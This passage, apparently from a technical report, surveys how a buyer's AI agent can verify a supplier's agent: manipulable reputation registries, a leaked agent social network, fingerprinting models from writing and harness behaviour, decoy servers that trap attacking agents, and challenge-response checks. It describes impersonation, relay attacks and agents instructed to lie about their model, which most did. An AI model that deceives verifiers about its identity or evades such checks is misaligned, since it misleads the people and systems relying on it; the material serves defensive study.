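The registry's own summary function calculates a plain average, so an attacker can move it as far as they like with a single extreme rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single added rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

Software can reject such values. QuickNode, which runs a search site for the registry, counts only entries between 0 and 100 with labels that suggest a score. An attacker can then still add top marks. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, the number of additional ratings of 100 it needs to reach a threshold τ is

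k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90. At the median fee on Base of $0.0027 per rating, this costs less than three cents. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one. The fee in the earlier example would have to be about $895 to keep the seller honest, so these transaction fees fall far short of what would deter it.

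A median would be harder to manipulate than an average, because an attacker needs about half of all ratings to control it, but at a fraction of a cent each, those ratings are easy to buy. Choosing which reviewers to count is better protection. The live registry's summary function requires the caller to list whose ratings to include, so the purchasing agent could list only companies it already knows. The public record would then work much like asking business contacts for references, and would lose most of its reach. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of the registry, found that agents rarely rate each other and that the network of ratings is sparse, so the purchasing agent might find no reviewer it knows.

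Combining records from several blockchains doesn't solve this. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores had almost no correlation (0.05). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes giving each agent one identity and one combined score across all blockchains. Xiong and colleagues advise making the ratings on each blockchain reliable first, because otherwise the combined score would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the rest.

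These figures come from a young market with very little money in it. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total. A false rating costs far less than that. The manufacturer's orders would attract more determined attackers than the ones in this data, and might also attract reviewers with more to lose if their own reputations suffered.

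### Moltbook: speaking under someone else's name

A record can also mislead if someone else gains control of the agent's name, even when nobody has faked a rating. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. Each agent logs in with an API key and builds a visible history of posts and votes.

In February the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had been able to read and change Moltbook's entire database. The database's access key was in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. This is normal for that type of database if the operator also sets rules about which rows each visitor may see, but Moltbook had not done so. Wiz found about 1.5 million login keys for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Moltbook closed the gap within hours of the report.

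Anyone who found the same gap earlier could have posted as any agent on the site, including the best known, and the posts would have appeared alongside that agent's genuine history. Outsiders could also edit the database, so even old posts were no longer reliable evidence of what an agent had written. Private messages were exposed too, so if an agent tested a contact's identity by asking about an earlier conversation, an intruder might have given the right answer. Wiz showed that all this was possible but did not show that anyone had done it.

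The database also showed that around 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. A reader who saw fifty agents agree could not have known whether one person owned them all.

### How a genuine record can mislead

An agent may earn every good rating honestly and still plan to cheat on its last order. The seller in the example makes $150 per order and has a 95% chance of another order after each one, so its expected future profit is 150 × 0.95/0.05 = $2,850. It loses only that amount if it ruins its reputation and leaves the market. If a customer offers to pay in advance for an unusually large order with the same profit margin, cheating becomes worthwhile once the price exceeds about $3,350. An entry fee doesn't deter the seller, because it doesn't intend to return.

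The manufacturer should therefore limit what it risks on one order, however good the ratings are. *AgentValve* makes the same point about software that turns a score directly into a payment decision, because a reputation system does not itself cap the amount at risk. Staged payments or payment on delivery would keep what the seller could gain by cheating below what it stands to lose.

An owner who wants to leave the market can also sell the name. The example seller's record is worth at most $2,850 to an honest owner, but a fraudster who expects to take $10,000 with it can pay more than that and still profit. In ERC-8004, ownership is transferable by design. The contract deletes the agent's payment address when the owner changes, and the new owner has to prove control of a new one, but the ratings stay. Another Ethereum draft, which covers trust between named parties on the blockchain, says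 that whoever receives a name inherits the trust others have placed in it. It suggests that statements of trust should expire quickly, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

For example, Agent8 registered on Base in February 2026, and two months later it had about 1,200 reviews and had changed owners six times, according to the *Agent8* page on RNWY, a site that tracks registered agents. The page doesn't show that anyone paid for the agent, and some transfers may have been between wallets of the same person. The purchasing agent could look up the date of the last transfer and count only the ratings since then. This fails if the seller hands over the private key or sells the company that owns the agent, since the registry records neither.

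Even without a sale, an operator may change the model and keep the name. Earlier ratings can still be useful after a sale or a model change, because a buyer needs reliable deliveries, not identical sentences. A developer in the forum discussion *ERC-8004* was therefore too sweeping in objecting that ratings of such agents have little predictive value because the same agent won't produce the same results after a sale. However, ratings of an earlier model can hide a decline for a long time. If an agent has 1,000 ratings averaging 98, and its new model then receives 50 ratings averaging 50, the overall average is still 95.7.

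The registry would need to separate the two periods, but the registration file in Ethereum's draft has no required field for the model. Chain.Love recommends that reviewers record the model and version in the file attached to each rating. Reviewers would have to get this information from the agent's operator, who may have reasons to withhold it.

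## Recognising a model by what it writes and does: controlled experiments

A buyer who can't rely on an operator to name its model can try to identify the model from the agent's messages and actions. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a set of patterns in what an agent writes or does that helps identify which model or harness it runs on. The purchasing agent could use one to check whether the supplier's upgrade happened, or to notice an unannounced change.

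### Why models leave fingerprints

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. Training sets these probabilities, so models from different developers tend to choose different words. When reporting a late shipment, for example, one model may usually write "delayed" and another "behind schedule". A single word is weak evidence of which model wrote a text, but a page contains hundreds of such choices. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, told five companies' models apart with 97% accuracy from their replies alone.

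Models also differ in what they do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured the behaviour of 12 model configurations in nine sets of tests. In a test of ability, the models largely found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was specific to individual models. In tests of whether agents keep to a policy during tasks, this share reached about 97%. A verifier can therefore learn more about which model is running from how an agent applies a company's rules than from which exam questions it gets wrong.

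An agent's description of its own behaviour is a poor substitute for observing it. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation to models and asked how they would act, the answers barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Other models' answers about themselves still predicted the same behaviour better (0.35), so such descriptions would fit almost any agent.

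An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, which determines how long to wait for a slow command, whether to run several tool calls at once, and how much of a long document to pass to the model. Because these rules are written into the code, they vary much less from one run to the next than the model's wording does.

### How a classifier compares texts

Pasquini and colleagues use a simple classifier that works in five steps:

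1. It breaks each word into overlapping fragments of two to five characters. "Late" gives "la", "at", "te", "lat", "ate" and "late".
2. It counts the fragments and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. Each text becomes a long list of numbers.
3. It averages the lists for everything the agent wrote in one session. The result is the session's fingerprint.
4. It looks up a *template* for each known model, which is the average fingerprint of several earlier sessions.
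5. It subtracts the average of all models from the fingerprint and the templates, so that fragments common to every model carry little weight, and picks the most similar template.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. Suppose that only two fragments matter and that, after the subtraction, the template for model A is (3, −1), the one for model B is (−2, 2), and the new session's fingerprint is (2, 0). The similarity to A is

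(2 × 3 + 0 × (−1)) / (√4 × √10) = 0.95,

while the similarity to B is −0.71, so the classifier chooses A. To add a new model, the researchers only have to record a few of its sessions. More complex methods did no better on known models and worse on new ones.

How much a text reveals depends on what the agent has to write. Most models fill in a date field in the same way, but they explain a delay differently. Pasquini and colleagues use the term *gate* for each point at which an agent supplies input. They define a gate's discriminative power, δ, as the average distance between the inputs of two different configurations. For configurations whose inputs *x* have probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the distance is

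TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is 0 if they always behave alike and 1 if their inputs never overlap.

Take a form that asks why an order is late. Model A writes "delayed" 80% of the time and "behind schedule" 20% of the time, while model B does so 30% and 70% of the time. With two models there is only one pair, so

δ = ½ (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5.

If both models are equally likely beforehand, the best strategy is to guess A after "delayed" and B after "behind schedule", which is right (1 + δ)/2 = 75% of the time. With five independent answers, the best guess is right 89% of the time, and with ten, 96%. Real answers are less informative because they aren't independent. In one session, for example, an agent running Kimi-K3 reused texts it had written earlier and changed only the name of the site.

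The average can also be high when two of the models are indistinguishable. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If 104 pairs never overlap and the two models in the last pair write identically, δ is 0.99, but the gate can't tell those two apart.

### Asking a model to name another

The purchasing agent already has a language model, so it could use that model to identify who wrote a message. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, tested this with nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral). Each model read answers by itself and the others, and chose one of the families or "Cannot Identify". The answers came from six datasets covering mathematics, programming, news summaries, conversation, politics and moral dilemmas.

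The identifiers named the right family in 33.8% of cases when the model that wrote the text was released before the identifiers' training data ended, and in 14.9% when it was released later. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. The identifiers did worse than that on newer models, perhaps because they preferred families they knew or often chose "Cannot Identify".

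Choi and colleagues conclude that identifiers benefit from having seen a model's output in training. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect. By the dates they list, at most four of the nine models that wrote the texts came out before the training cut-off of any identifier whose cut-off is known, and none came out before the cut-off of the identifiers whose training data ended in 2023. Comparing models released before and after an identifier's cut-off therefore also changes which models wrote the texts and which judged them.

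Many identifiers recognised their own family in over 90% of cases. This sounds impressive, but a model that always named its own family would score 100%. The F1 score, which Choi and colleagues also report, penalises such answers. It combines *recall*, the share of GPT texts that the identifier labels "GPT", with *precision*, the share of its "GPT" labels that are correct. On mathematics, GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family. Two of the nine authors were GPT models, so an identifier that always answered "GPT" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9, which gives

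F1 = 2 × (2/9 × 1) / (2/9 + 1) = 0.36.

The mathematics result is therefore hardly any evidence that GPT models recognised their relatives. In a further check, GPT identifiers scored 0.02 or less on every other family, as expected if they almost always named their own. Claude models scored 0.42 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Shuffling the answer options changed little, which rules out a habit of picking the first option, but the models may still have favoured a familiar name.

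Exact versions were even harder to identify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified GPT-4o-mini in 26% of cases and never identified Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from its own developer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Do models recognise their own writing?

If models could recognise their own writing, the supplier's sales agent could disown a forged message, and instances of the same model could find each other without keys. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether models can do this.

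Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models have some ability to tell their own text from that of people or other models. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported that Llama 3 8B could pick out its own text from a pair even when a comparable model had written the other one, though less reliably when both texts were the same length. But Davidson and colleagues (2024) found that models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

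In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) then tested ten models on 2,000 texts, a tenth of them written by each model. They asked the models whether they had written a given text. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the longer texts, they picked a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although these models had written only 40% of the texts.

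Part of this failure may have little to do with style. In its reasoning, GPT-5 ruled out the option "GPT-5" on the grounds that no such model had been released. It also wrote that it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. A model can therefore give the wrong answer because it lacks information about its own name or answers cautiously, even if it detects a familiar style.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences between the tests. They evaluated up to 21 models in several formats. Models generally did better when comparing two texts than when judging one alone, and their accuracy varied with the type of text. So a model may be able to tell its own summary from a person's but not pick its own name from a list of ten. The purchasing agent's task is closer to picking from a list, because it receives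 one message from a sender that could be running any model.

The same experiments confirmed that models tend to claim better writing. The higher a model's public rating was relative to the other author's, the more accurately it recognised its own text, and against much stronger authors its accuracy fell below chance. An impostor running a stronger model than the sales agent's might therefore get the sales agent to accept a forged message as its own. Quality is only part of the explanation, however. St. Amand and colleagues estimate that 21 of 23 model configurations would beat chance in comparisons of two texts when the other author had the same rating.

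A model may recognise a voice more than an author. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 85% to 88% to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero to having written human text. But the probability was about as high for summaries from its *base model*, the version that existed before its developers trained it as an assistant. When a short instruction had the model write as a librarian, it later assigned a probability of 89% to having written the text. When the instruction was to write as a pirate, the probability was 5%.

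Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may check a text against internal traces of what it meant to write. A new instance that reads the text later would presumably lack those traces. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it reads. The purchasing agent could use this method on an open model running on its own server, but not on the supplier's model.

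Training can also make a model claim another model's text as its own. St. Amand and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS 20B and text by a Qwen model, and the trained model also ranked Qwen's answers higher when it acted as a judge. A sales agent's claim that it wrote a text is therefore weak evidence, and an external classifier with stored samples is a better tool.

### Decoys that ask for paperwork

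Pasquini and colleagues built such a classifier to identify the software behind cyberattacks. A company under attack sees only the requests and commands that reach its machines, much as the purchasing agent sees only the sales agent's messages.

The researchers set up decoy services that offered passwords and keys, and required a visiting agent to fill in forms before it could have them. They called the decoys "shibboleth traps", after a biblical story in which the pronunciation of a word revealed where a speaker came from. One decoy used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A visit went like this:

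1. The agent found a server that offered access keys for electricity substations.
2. To open a session, it had to state which model it ran on. The server rejected placeholders and the names of retired models.
3. When it asked for the keys, the server requested a log entry, a risk assessment, and a note on how to undo the change.
4. The server released the keys once it had accepted all the texts.

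A second decoy used A2A and asked for a change request in several sections. A third used SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and for this one the researchers analysed only the names that agents gave. The researchers sent agents built from 15 models to attack the decoys. Most ran in three popular harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode), while Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. Each run had one of seven goals, such as stealing data or gaining lasting access.

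| Evidence used to name the model | MCP decoy | A2A decoy |
|---|---|---|
| The name the agent gave | 88% | 90% |
| Its writing | 45% | 54% |
| Its writing, with a goal the classifier had not seen | 36% | 54% |
| Its writing, in a harness the classifier had not seen | 41% | 51% |
| The name if valid, otherwise the writing | 91% | 92% |

The overall accuracy of about 90% thus comes mostly from agents giving their true names. Identification from writing alone was much less accurate, though still far better than the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 models. Its accuracy also varied widely between models: it was 81% for Grok-4.6 and 21% for GLM-5.3.

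Of the 16,925 names that agents sent, 7,854 belonged to a different model or to none. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six names of retired models before its own. The researchers therefore used the first valid name that was not on a list of common false ones. This name was correct in 89% of runs across the three decoys, compared with 76% for the first name sent.

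In a separate comparison, agents gave their real model name in 14 of 15 runs when it was a routine field to fill in, but in none of 30 runs when an instruction to reveal it was hidden in the server's text. The agents recognised the instruction as an attack.

Accuracy may be somewhat lower for other models, because an automated process designed the decoys and revised them after trials with the five models, out of 15, that were hardest to identify. The agents also wrote several paragraphs of free text per visit. Routine order confirmations contain less, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on them.

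### Recognising the harness

To identify the harness, Pasquini and colleagues built a fourth decoy that never asked the agent what it was. It posed as a system for updating a company's servers and observed three things:

- *Hidden passwords.* A log contained three credentials in different formats. Some harnesses shorten such strings before the model sees them. If the agent later tried to log in with a shortened credential, the missing characters showed which harness had cut it.
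- *Waiting time.* The server took 150 seconds to answer one request. Some harnesses cancel a command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model continue with something else.
- *Parallel work.* The instructions told the agent to check several servers. If the model requested all the checks in one step, some harnesses ran them at once and others ran them one after another.

The researchers wrote their rules before the test runs, largely from the source code of about twenty harnesses. The rules picked the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs: 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code. Three of the six errors occurred in short sessions that left too little evidence. In the other three, the evidence pointed to the wrong harness. For example, a model that requests only one check at a time makes its harness look like one that can't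 run several at once.

In this test, Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, which ran no other model. Some of what looks like Claude Code's signature may therefore come from the model. Operators can also easily change harness rules. Editing the waiting time or turning off password masking removes the corresponding evidence, although few operators would think to do this unless they knew about the test.

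### When agents hide their names

An attacker who knows about the decoys can tell the agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six of the models on the A2A decoy. They told each agent never to reveal its model and to name a specific other model instead.

| | No instruction | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name identifies the model | 95% | 8% |
| Writing identifies the model | 81% | 77% |

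The agents gave the false name in 92% of the runs, but their writing changed little. Identification from writing was more accurate than the 54% in the main experiment, probably because this test covered only six models and one goal.

The accuracy of the combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepted any valid name. The researchers suggest accepting a stated name only if the classifier has a template for that model, and otherwise going by the writing. This raised accuracy to 79%. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models without a template, and the revised rule would still accept an agent that falsely claimed to be one of the 15 models with one. It would be safer to compare the stated name with the writing every time and treat a mismatch as a warning, although this classifier is so unreliable that many honest agents would trigger the warning too.

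The agents in this test hid their names but didn't try to change their style. Asvin G.'s pirate example shows how much a short instruction can change a model's writing, at least by the model's own judgement. An impostor could also show its model fifty of the sales agent's old messages and ask for another in the same style, or have a second model rewrite the text. The classifier relies on fragments of words, which a rewrite changes. These experiments don't show that it would still work against such attempts.

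### Browsing agents and shell commands

Actions may be harder to disguise than prose, since an agent has to take certain steps to finish its task. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies that identified models by their actions. Lugoloobi and colleagues (2026) identified which of 14 models was behind a browsing agent from the actions and timings that a website recorded. In *Trace*, Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) used the commands that attacking agents typed on a decoy computer to identify the models behind them, and named the right family in 98% of sessions.

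*Trace* set an easier task, so its 98%, compared with 36% to 54% for writing alone, doesn't show that commands are better evidence than prose. It had seven candidates instead of 15, and only one model from each family, so the classifier never had to separate close relatives such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. All sessions came from a single scenario, and the classifier had trained on sessions of the same type. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same sessions.

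Which method a verifier can use depends on how it interacts with the agent. A website can time an agent's clicks, and a server can log its commands. The purchasing agent receives messages through A2A, so it has the text and time of each reply. Reply times also depend on the network and on how busy the model's provider is.

### What a match leaves open

Suppose the purchasing agent knows which model the sales agent uses and has a classifier as accurate as the one on the A2A decoy. That classifier put the right model first in 54% of runs and among its top three in 78%. The purchasing agent could accept a sender only if the expected model comes first, or be more lenient and accept any of the top three. If the sales agent's model is about as easy to recognise as the average, the error rates follow from the two figures:

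| Rule | Rejects the genuine agent | Accepts an impostor on another of the 15 models | Accepts an impostor on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model comes first | 46% | 3% | 54% |
| Expected model is in the top three | 22% | 16% | 78% |

The strict rule rejects the genuine agent almost half the time, so the fingerprint isn't enough on its own for deciding whether to accept an order. Longer texts and several sessions should help, but no amount of text can distinguish the genuine agent from an impostor that runs on the same model with similar instructions. Millions of people may use that model, and anyone can rent it for a few cents per message. The supplier's fifty instances would also all match the fingerprint.

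A classifier that picks the nearest template is also limited by its list of candidates. It always returns a model on that list, even if the sender runs a newer one. It could answer "none of these" when no template is close enough, but it would then also reject some genuine agents whose messages are unusual. A decoy on the open internet recorded an agent that ran DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the 15 candidates, so the model's name can only have come from the agent itself.

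The purchasing agent faces a similar problem when the supplier upgrades to a new model version. A changed fingerprint could mean either an honest upgrade or an impostor using a different model. If the fingerprint stays the same, the upgrade may have been minor or may not have happened. The supplier could name the new model and provide sample messages, which the purchasing agent could use to build a template. But an impostor with access to the same model would match that template too.

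The fingerprint is more useful between upgrades. The purchasing agent has eight months of the sales agent's messages and can build a template from them without knowing which model wrote them. If the style later changes and the supplier hasn't announced an upgrade, the provider may have substituted a cheaper model, or someone else may be using the key. The purchasing agent can't tell from the text which has happened, but it can hold the order and have someone phone the supplier.

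## Asking the agent to prove itself: challenge experiments

The purchasing agent can often learn more about the sales agent by choosing what to ask it than by classifying its ordinary messages. In a *challenge-response* check, the verifier sets a fresh question or task and judges the answer. The simplest challenge is to sign a random number, which shows only that the sales agent can use a certain key. Other challenges test what the agent remembers, what it can do, or which model it runs on.

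### What a right answer shows

A useful challenge is easier for the genuine agent than for an impostor, and the verifier must be able to judge the answer.

| What the challenge tests | Example | What a right answer shows | Who else could give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of a secret | Sign this random number | The sender can use the registered key | A copy, or a thief with the key |
| Memory of shared dealings | What did you offer us after the late delivery in March? | The sender has access to a record of the dealings | A copy, a thief with the memory file, or an accountant who saw the credit note |
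| A capability | Summarise this text and calculate its SHA-256 digest within 20 seconds | The sender can get the task done now | Almost any working agent |
| A particular model | Pick a number from 1 to 10, fifty times over | The answers resemble those of the expected model | Anyone who rents the same model |

Capability is the weakest evidence of identity, because thousands of agents can summarise a text. The purchasing agent may still want to test capability, since even a genuine sales agent is no use while its connection to its order database is broken.

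### AgentDID: a signature, a task and a transcript

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of a key, a capability and a shared conversation. Each agent has two key pairs and a decentralised identifier on a blockchain. The operator uses an administrative key to change the agent's blockchain entry, and the agent signs with an operational key, so a thief who takes only the operational key can't change the entry.

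Issuers sign credentials about the agent's origin, model, tools and test results. To check the model, an issuer sends a new prompt and looks for a *watermark* in the answer. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's software adds as it writes, and anyone can detect it with public information.

When the purchasing agent later meets the sales agent, the check has three parts:

1. *Credentials.* The sales agent presents its credentials and signs a nonce with its operational key. The purchasing agent checks them as it would any other credentials, using the public key from the blockchain.
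2. *Readiness probe.* The purchasing agent sends a new text and asks for a summary, today's date and the text's SHA-256 digest. The sales agent must use one tool for the date and another for the digest, and reply before a deadline that depends on the task and the network. The purchasing agent calculates the digest itself and has a language model judge whether the rest of the reply fits the tools' output.
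3. *Context check.* Both agents put their record of the conversation into a standard format and calculate its digest. The sales agent signs its digest, and the purchasing agent compares the two.

The context check can catch an agent that has restarted and lost recent messages. If the purchasing agent had just reduced an order from 500 parts to 50, a sales agent that had lost that message would have a different digest.

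Xu and colleagues tested a prototype on an Ethereum test network. Registering an agent took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices on the main network. The credential check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long because of the language model, and the context check took less than a second. Together, the three checks took close to 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran them or fifty pairs at once.

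That is fast enough for a parts order, but too slow to repeat before every message in a quick negotiation. These experiments measured speed and cost but included no impostor, so the case for AgentDID's security rests on a theorem.

### What the theorem leaves out

According to the theorem, an attacker with realistic computing power has only a *negligible* probability of getting an honest verifier to accept a false identity or state, even if the attacker controls the network and any number of agents. In cryptography, a probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n, which sets the key length, increases.

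Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can forge signatures or credentials, defeat the watermark, or find two texts with the same digest. They also assume that operators and issuers do their jobs correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an issuer that certifies an impostor as the supplier's agent, regardless of key length.

According to the proof, any successful attack would break one of the assumptions. It lists three ways to fake an identity: signing without the private key, producing a credential that the issuer never signed, or changing the public key in the agent's entry. The list omits an attacker who takes over the sales agent and signs with its real key, although the theorem allows attackers to take over agents. The result therefore holds only if signing with an agent's real key never counts as faking an identity.

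The argument about the readiness probe depends on Xu and colleagues defining readiness by visible behaviour, so that an agent is ready if it returns a correct, signed answer in time. Suppose the sales agent's digest tool has failed and the agent sends the text to an outside service instead. The agent still passes, as it should under this definition. But if it would also send the manufacturer's confidential drawings to outside services, the purchasing agent has missed an important risk.

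The context check has a similar gap, because a compromised agent can pass it without remembering the conversation. If the sales agent has lost the conversation but an intruder has kept a copy, the intruder can calculate the digest and give it to the sales agent to sign. The signature is genuine and the digests match, so the check passes. According to the proof, a false result requires a forged signature or two conversations with the same digest, but this attack uses neither.

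This can also happen without an intruder. The harness may calculate the digest from a log on disk while the model sees only the last few messages. The purchasing agent could send a random number for both agents to put at the start of the text they hash. Whoever calculates the digest would then need the whole conversation at that moment, not just an old digest. But the model still might not use the earlier messages, and asking how many parts the order is for would test that more directly.

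### Asking which model is answering

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it, because models often get it wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a false name or developer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B named DeepMind as its developer. An operator can also dictate the answer with one line of instructions.

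LLMmap asks up to eight varied questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different instructions. A model asked about the size of its training set may make up a figure, but even that can help identify it, because different models tend to make up different figures. In the original tests, LLMmap picked the right model from 42 versions more than 95% of the time.

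In their later work on decoys, Pasquini and colleagues call this kind of test *active* because the verifier chooses the model's input. The decoys were passive by this definition, since they only recorded what visiting agents did.

LLMmap has done much worse in other settings. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, adapted it to 24 newer models running in coding harnesses, where it was right 45% to 57% of the time. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap's eight questions for a different task, finding the parent model from which another model was developed. The right parent ranked first in 5 of 22 cases.

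*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model that the service claims to run. It doesn't identify which model the service is actually running. The verifier sends the service and the copy the same prompts several times and counts how often two answers have the same word, or part of a word, in the same position. If the service is running the claimed model, answers from different sources should agree about as often as answers from the same source.

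Some difference will arise by chance. To find out how much, the verifier's software mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, the verifier concludes that the models or their settings differ.

### Sellers with a reason to cheat

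Many companies get their models through resellers, which could save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well customers could detect this. One cheap substitute is a *quantised* model, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less memory.

Most text-based tests failed to detect quantised models. Classifiers distinguished the quantised models' answers from the originals' with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than chance. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and a quantised version scored 77.8%. Model Equality Testing rarely detected quantisation in smaller models. For larger models, its detection rate was about 5% when a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, the same as its false alarm rate.

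Comparing answers word for word didn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the models, and found no exact matches, even with random choice switched off, which in theory should make a model always give the same answer to the same prompt. They attribute the mismatches to differences in hardware and software.

The purchasing agent can probably accept a quantised sales agent that behaves almost exactly as before, but a reseller that recognises the test is a bigger problem. If the test uses fixed, published questions, the reseller can pass by sending those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Random questions might also be easy to recognise if their format is unusual.

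Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from *log probabilities*, which show how likely a word was according to the probabilities the model assigned. But many services don't reveal them, and the customer needs a copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust solution, but researchers have since extracted attestation keys from such hardware.

### Three tests from 2026

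In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler kind of question, which asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They ask five such questions, 50 times each. Models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different options.

Suppose a trusted copy chose 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers, while the service under test chose it in 20 of 50. If both ran the same model, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. This probability is the *p-value*. The researchers calculate one for each question and combine them with the formula

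T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005, so a single revealing question is enough to raise the alarm. A plain average of the five values would be about 0.4, which would hide that question's result.

Wang and colleagues identify models by how they work. Their system, LIDAR, gives a coding agent three small repair jobs, each in two versions:

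- In one version of the first job, the instructions tell the agent to run a test before it finishes. In the other, it decides for itself.
- In the second job, the first test run either works normally or fails with a temporary error.
- In the third, the supplied tests either agree with the instructions or contradict them.

LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent runs a test after its last edit, and compares them with those from earlier runs by known models. In one job, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after changing it, while MiniMax M3 also looked up related code and ran the tests.

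*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provokes errors instead. It tells an agent to copy an awkward string into a tool call, such as one with an invisible character between "ID-" and "892". Different models split text into pieces differently before processing it, and some damage the string as they copy it. In this example, Llama 3 models often added a line break, which the tool rejected. The smaller model then tended to cut the string short and fail again, while the larger one more often corrected the format. Accuracy fell from 96% to 77% when the researchers counted such repairs but ignored their order.

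| Study | Candidate models | One check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 16 | 250 short questions | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four claimed models |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | Six coding runs | Right model named in 91% to 99% of checks, depending on the harness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 | 50 strings | Right model named in 96% of checks (93% with ten strings, 65% with one) |

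Miao and colleagues' percentage is for deciding whether a service matches its claim, while the other two are for picking a model's name from a list. All three come from tests in which the researchers knew every possible model. When Wang and colleagues included models that LIDAR had no samples of, LIDAR wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those models' runs as coming from a model it knew. It accepted and correctly named only 71% to 76% of the runs by models it did know.

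An agent can also fail a challenge because its instructions or settings have changed, even though the model is the same. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a neutral persona, or a long neutral text to read first, it failed every audit. The sales agent has long instructions about its role, so comparing it with the bare model would probably raise a false alarm. The purchasing agent could instead take its reference answers from the sales agent itself, at a time when it has other reasons to trust that agent. It would have to repeat this whenever the supplier rewrote the instructions.

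The audit is cheap, at an estimated $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models with cost estimates. LIDAR is harder to use between companies because the verifier must run the harness on its own machine, so it is more useful to a supplier checking its model provider than to the supplier's customers. AgentTrace needs the agent to show its failed tool calls, and software that cleans up strings before they reach the tool may remove the errors. Zhao and colleagues also tested only older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may copy the strings correctly.

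LIDAR and AgentTrace worked nearly as well when agents were told to hide their names. Deliberate imitation is a greater threat. Wang and colleagues cite a study, GhostPrint, in which a provider could train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, but they didn't test LIDAR against such imitation.

### When the answer comes from someone else

An impostor may not need to answer a challenge at all if it can pass the question on to the genuine agent. This is a *relay attack*:

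```
Purchasing agent              Impostor              Sales agent
       |                          |                       |
       |--- 1. challenge -------->|                       |
       |                          |--- 2. challenge ----->|
       |                          |<-- 3. right answer ---|
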